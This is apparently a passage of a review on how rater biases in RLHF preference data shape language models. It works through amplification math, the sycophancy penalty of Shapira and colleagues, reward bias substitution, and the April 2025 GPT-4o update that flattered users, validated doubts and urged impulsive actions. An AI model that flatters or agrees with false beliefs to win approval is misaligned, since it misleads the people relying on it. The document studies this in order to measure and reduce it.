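inconsistency = (variance of the rater's scores within the theme) / (expected variance in a random set of the same rater's scores)

Suppose one rater gives every prompt about self-harm a 90 and every prompt about privacy a 30. A second reads each prompt closely and, in both themes, gives the severe half a 90 and the mild half a 30. Both would give the same scores if asked again. The first rater's inconsistency is 0 and the second's is about 1, so the filter would keep the rater who judges by topic and remove the one who distinguishes between cases.

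The filter also favours raters who see more harm. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and their average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is a directional bias rather than symmetric noise. But it may also mean that people with more permissive views draw finer distinctions within a theme, in which case the filter removes legitimate disagreement. Demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained little of the inconsistency, so the filter doesn't mainly exclude one social group.

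Only trusted harm labels could show which interpretation is right, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether this kind of filtering improves a reward model. They also suggest showing each rater 5–8% of items twice, with at least 20 others in between. This is better than their filter because it measures unreliability directly and doesn't penalise anyone for making distinctions. For a job of 10,000 ratings at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. Repeated items can't detect a stable bias, though, because a rater who always prefers longer answers will do so both times.

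### A hypothesis about distressed raters

Some people who label data for AI companies spend their days reading about violence and abuse. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that prolonged distress could change which answers these raters prefer. They expect distressed raters to favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation and are slow to suggest practical help. The paper presents no measurements to test this hypothesis.

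If a fraction f of judgements came from distressed raters, and distress raised the probability of choosing the validating answer by δ, the overall probability would rise by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an even choice becomes 53% to 47%. In a Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. RLHF can then amplify the difference. If λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the validating answer by e^(0.12/λ). At λ = 0.1, that is a factor of about 3.3, which turns even odds into 77% to 23%. The values of f, δ and λ are all illustrative.

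Shared working conditions would make the problem harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters.

The evidence for psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. It is unclear how far this evidence applies to people who compare chatbot answers, or whether strain affects their choices. Some CIFAR-10H workers became less accurate during a session, but the cause is unknown.

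The proposed audit would give language models 200 prompts, 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral facts and borderline safety cases. It would measure how early and how strongly the answers offer validation, and whether this is specific to distressing topics. A pilot would compare three training stages of one open model, Tulu 3 8B. Even a clear result could not identify the cause, since a company may have trained its model to be warm on purpose. A more direct test would follow individual raters and check whether their preferences change with exposure to distressing material, but only the companies and their contractors have those records. Researchers could also run a controlled experiment that puts some raters under stress, though it would need ethical review.

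### Which shifts have direct evidence

The table compares assumptions used in the theory with the evidence from these studies.

| Assumed shift | Evidence from real raters | What remains an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings follow earlier ratings | a large randomised experiment, for positive votes | that negative votes work the same way, and how much weight people give their own experience |
| Ratings depend on the learner's past behaviour | controlled experiments with virtual dogs | that people rate chatbots in the same way |
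| Standards drift over time | records from five marketplaces, with inflation separated from satisfaction in one | the exact share due to inflation |
| Wording changes the average rating | one pair of prompts in an audit | that the two prompts were equally harmful |
| Distress shifts preferences | none | the effect itself, its size and its direction |
| The total distortion is small | none, and marketplace inflation contradicts it | that the budget covers most of what goes wrong |

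The best-supported shifts are the ones that depend on history or drift over time, for which the theory offers the fewest guarantees.

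## Trained and deployed language models

A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model trained on their ratings. The effect depends on how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point and on which kinds of answers the starting model already gives.

### From a rater's bias to a model's answers

Suppose a chatbot can give two equally good answers, but only one agrees with the user. If raters choose the one that agrees 55% of the time, a Bradley-Terry reward model scores it higher by b = ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2.

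Let q be the probability that the starting model gives the agreeable answer, and p the probability after training. RLHF looks for the p that maximises

p·b − β·[p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

The first term is the extra reward from agreeing. The bracket is the KL divergence between the new model and the old one, and β is the strength of the penalty on it. Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives

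ln(p/(1 − p)) = ln(q/(1 − q)) + b/β

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by e^(b/β), the same rule as in the earlier example of distressed raters. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 7.4, which raises a probability of 50% to 88%. The table shows other cases for the same b.

| β | Factor | Starting at 50% | Starting at 10% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% | 1.2% |
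| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 86% | 36% |

At β = 1, a model that starts at even odds ends up reproducing the raters' 55%. At lower values it exaggerates their preference.

Rater bias can do harm even if agreement falls during training. Suppose the answer that disagrees is correct and its true reward is higher by 0.3. If the bias reduces this lead to 0.1, then at β = 0.1 training lowers the model's rate of agreement from 50% to 27%. With unbiased raters, the rate would have fallen to 5%.

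### When training increases agreement

Real models can give many agreeable answers and many corrections, with different rewards. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) define sycophancy as agreeing with a user's false belief and work out when training increases it. For a given prompt, training increases sycophancy exactly when the average of e^(reward/β) is higher among the starting model's agreeable answers than among its corrections. If β is large, this amounts to comparing the average rewards. If β is small, both averages depend mostly on the few highest-scoring answers.

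Training can therefore reduce agreement even when raters usually prefer it. Suppose all agreeable answers have the same reward. Nine in ten corrections lose to them 60% of the time, but one in ten is so clear that it wins 99% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeable answer in 54% of comparisons. But the clear corrections have such a high reward that training favours them, and agreement falls from 50% to 9% even at β = 1.

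Shapira and colleagues' counterexample has a few terrible answers that agree with the user, instead of a few excellent corrections. The terrible answers lower the average reward for agreement, so very light training reduces agreement. But with stronger training, at any β of 1 or below, agreement rises because the model learns to avoid the terrible answers and keeps the others that agree.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with the user, using factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the first answer given. For each question, they had a language model write 64 answers when told to agree with the user and 64 when told to correct the user. Open reward models gave the agreeable answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Some of this could be a preference for an encouraging style, because the instructions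 may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content.

They then had a different model write N answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement rose on the questions where agreeable answers had scored higher, and fell on the others. This is not very surprising, because the same reward model sorted the questions and picked the answers. But it does show that scores for answers written to instructions can predict how agreement will change when the reward model picks from another model's ordinary answers.

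Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. If A and C are the averages of e^(reward/β) for agreeable answers and corrections, the smallest penalty that stops agreement from growing is

β · ln(A/C)

or zero if C is larger. For the two equally good answers above, this equals b, so it removes the bias exactly. Shapira and colleagues prove that among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, the result is the closest to the one that ordinary RLHF would produce.

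However, the penalty only prevents sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level. In the example where bias raised wrong answers from 5% to 27%, the penalty would be zero. Using it also requires knowing which beliefs are false and having a detector of agreement that the model can't learn to evade. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, though they point out that Papadatos and Freedman had reduced sycophancy in 2024 with a simpler fixed penalty.

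### Removing one bias can strengthen another

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) study what else changes when designers correct a single bias. Suppose, for example, that a reward model adds 0.2 for long answers and 0.1 for confident ones, though neither length nor confidence makes an answer better. In the starting model, short answers are usually confident and long ones are usually hedged. Each answer's share after training is proportional to its starting share times e^(reward/β), with β = 0.1.

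| Type of answer | Starting share | Trained with both biases | Trained without the length bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, hedged | 40% | 48% | 22% |
| Long, confident | 10% | 33% | 15% |
| Short, hedged | 10% | 2% | 5% |
| Short, confident | 40% | 18% | 58% |
| All confident answers | 50% | 50% | 73% |

The bias towards length favoured hedged answers and so offset the bias towards confidence. Once the designers remove it, the model becomes overconfident.

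Lamparth and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. Compared with training without the penalty, the strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens and raised the model's expressed confidence from 0.80 to 0.84, but lowered its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes. It is less clear that the model had begun to exploit a second bias, because shorter answers leave less room for caveats, which could raise expressed confidence even if the reward model didn't favour it.

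Developers usually check a corrected reward model by having it score a fixed set of answers. This can't reveal the problem, because the scores don't depend on the starting model. If length and confidence had been unrelated in the starting model above, 73% of trained answers would have been confident both before and after the correction, but the same reward models would have given the fixed answers the same scores. Lamparth and colleagues prove that for any test of this kind, a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce identical results, even if the test includes the true reward of every answer.

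They also re-examined a published method for removing length bias. Across all prompts, it cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and among those, four of the five reward models now tended to give shorter answers higher rewards. In three of those four, this bias was stronger than the model's original bias for or against length.

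The remedy is to train a model on the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to select answers, and then measure several features of the output along with its quality. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that came with all the necessary measurements. The remedy also requires a list of the biases that might grow and a measure of true reward, both of which are hard to obtain for chatbot answers.

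### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

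In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It gave more detail a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also included changes to the use of memory and more recent data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

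ChatGPT users rate answers to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias towards agreement is strongest in this situation, because a rater who shares the mistake in the prompt will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it.

The e^(b/β) rule shows how adding a new signal could make a model favor agreeable answers. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 above an agreeable answer, while user feedback scores the agreeable answer 0.4 above the correction. If β = 0.1 and both answers start out equally likely, a model trained on the primary signal alone gives the agreeable answer 5% of the time. This rises to 17% if user feedback gets a fifth of the total weight, and to 62% if it gets half. These numbers are invented because OpenAI's posts don't give the real weights.

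OpenAI's testing missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they can share the training signal's bias and favor a model that has learned to please raters. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly" off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

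Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and revise its use of feedback to emphasise long-term satisfaction. That emphasis might weaken the incentive to flatter users, but long-term satisfaction is still a rating and can also differ from the true reward.

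### Why the incident cannot isolate the cause

The GPT-4o case fits the explanation that user ratings make models sycophantic but can't establish it, although it is often cited as proof. The update combined three changes, and comparing it with the previous version covers only two of the eight possible combinations (all three changes and none). User feedback could have caused the problem alone, or only together with the other changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually but that they may have done harm in combination. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect.

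The thumbs signal itself could have increased agreement in two ways, through biased ratings or by diluting the primary signal. In the example above, replacing user feedback with a signal that scores both answers equally, at half the total weight, raises agreement from 5% to 18% through dilution alone. To measure the effect of biased ratings, OpenAI would need to train otherwise identical models with the thumbs signal, without it, and with an uninformative signal of the same weight.

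### Controlled comparisons from 2026

Researchers have since tested parts of this explanation separately, although not with thumbs data from a deployed chatbot. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human preferences. The closest to ChatGPT's feedback is Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. Users there preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, they chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time.

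If all of this preference for agreement were bias, b would be about 0.36. But agreement is often right, and much of the preference appeared where the user had made a valid claim. The worrying cases are invalid claims about moral or personal matters. In these cases, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3 points in a dataset from paid crowdworkers. In a third dataset, collected from five countries to study differences in values, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more often than it won. The bias therefore depends on who rates and what they rate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these labels, so they can't say how much of the bias a model would learn from them.

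In one experiment, researchers trained language models using grades from a machine judge. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they used a language model to draft one set of grading instructions that emphasised the value and another that emphasised its opposite. The supportiveness instructions, for example, rewarded answers that validate the user's views. After 1,000 training steps, models graded on the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models graded on the opposites. The rate was higher for all 20 values than for their opposites, and the gap grew throughout training.

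Only the instructions differed within each pair, so this comparison isolates their effect, which the GPT-4o incident does not. But the effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

Memory can also increase agreement without any change in the ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 existing models with a short user profile placed before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 in GPT-4o Mini. This makes it even harder to attribute the GPT-4o incident to thumbs-up and thumbs-down data alone.

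*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) examines whether preference training is the main source of sycophancy. The study tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The table shows the percentage-point change in sycophancy during preference training, which followed fine-tuning on example answers.

| Model | Dropping a correct answer when the user objects | Echoing the user's opinions | Sycophancy in personal advice |
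|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | −5.4 | 0.0 | −2.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +3.3 | +2.2 | +4.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B | −5.8 | +7.2 | −0.8 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons. Before preference training, the fine-tuned models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed afterward. OLMo 3's largest later increase, 11.7 points in echoing opinions, came from a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers and used no preferences.

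The stage of training at which sycophancy arises also depends on the behaviour measured. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. After pretraining alone, models already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt, especially one attributed to a professor. But they mostly kept their own answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They gave in much more often after further training, starting with fine-tuning on example answers. Preference training then reduced this behaviour in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2.

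These findings are consistent with the theory, which predicts that preference training can increase or decrease agreement. But they mean that a model's sycophancy is not in itself evidence that its raters were biased. A fall in sycophancy during preference training doesn't show that the raters were unbiased either, because unbiased raters might have reduced it further.

Yang and colleagues also note that raters' bias could enter before preference training. Much of the fine-tuning data came from more advanced models already trained on preferences. A bias among those models' raters could have passed into the example answers, and in the stage-by-stage comparison it would then appear to come from fine-tuning.
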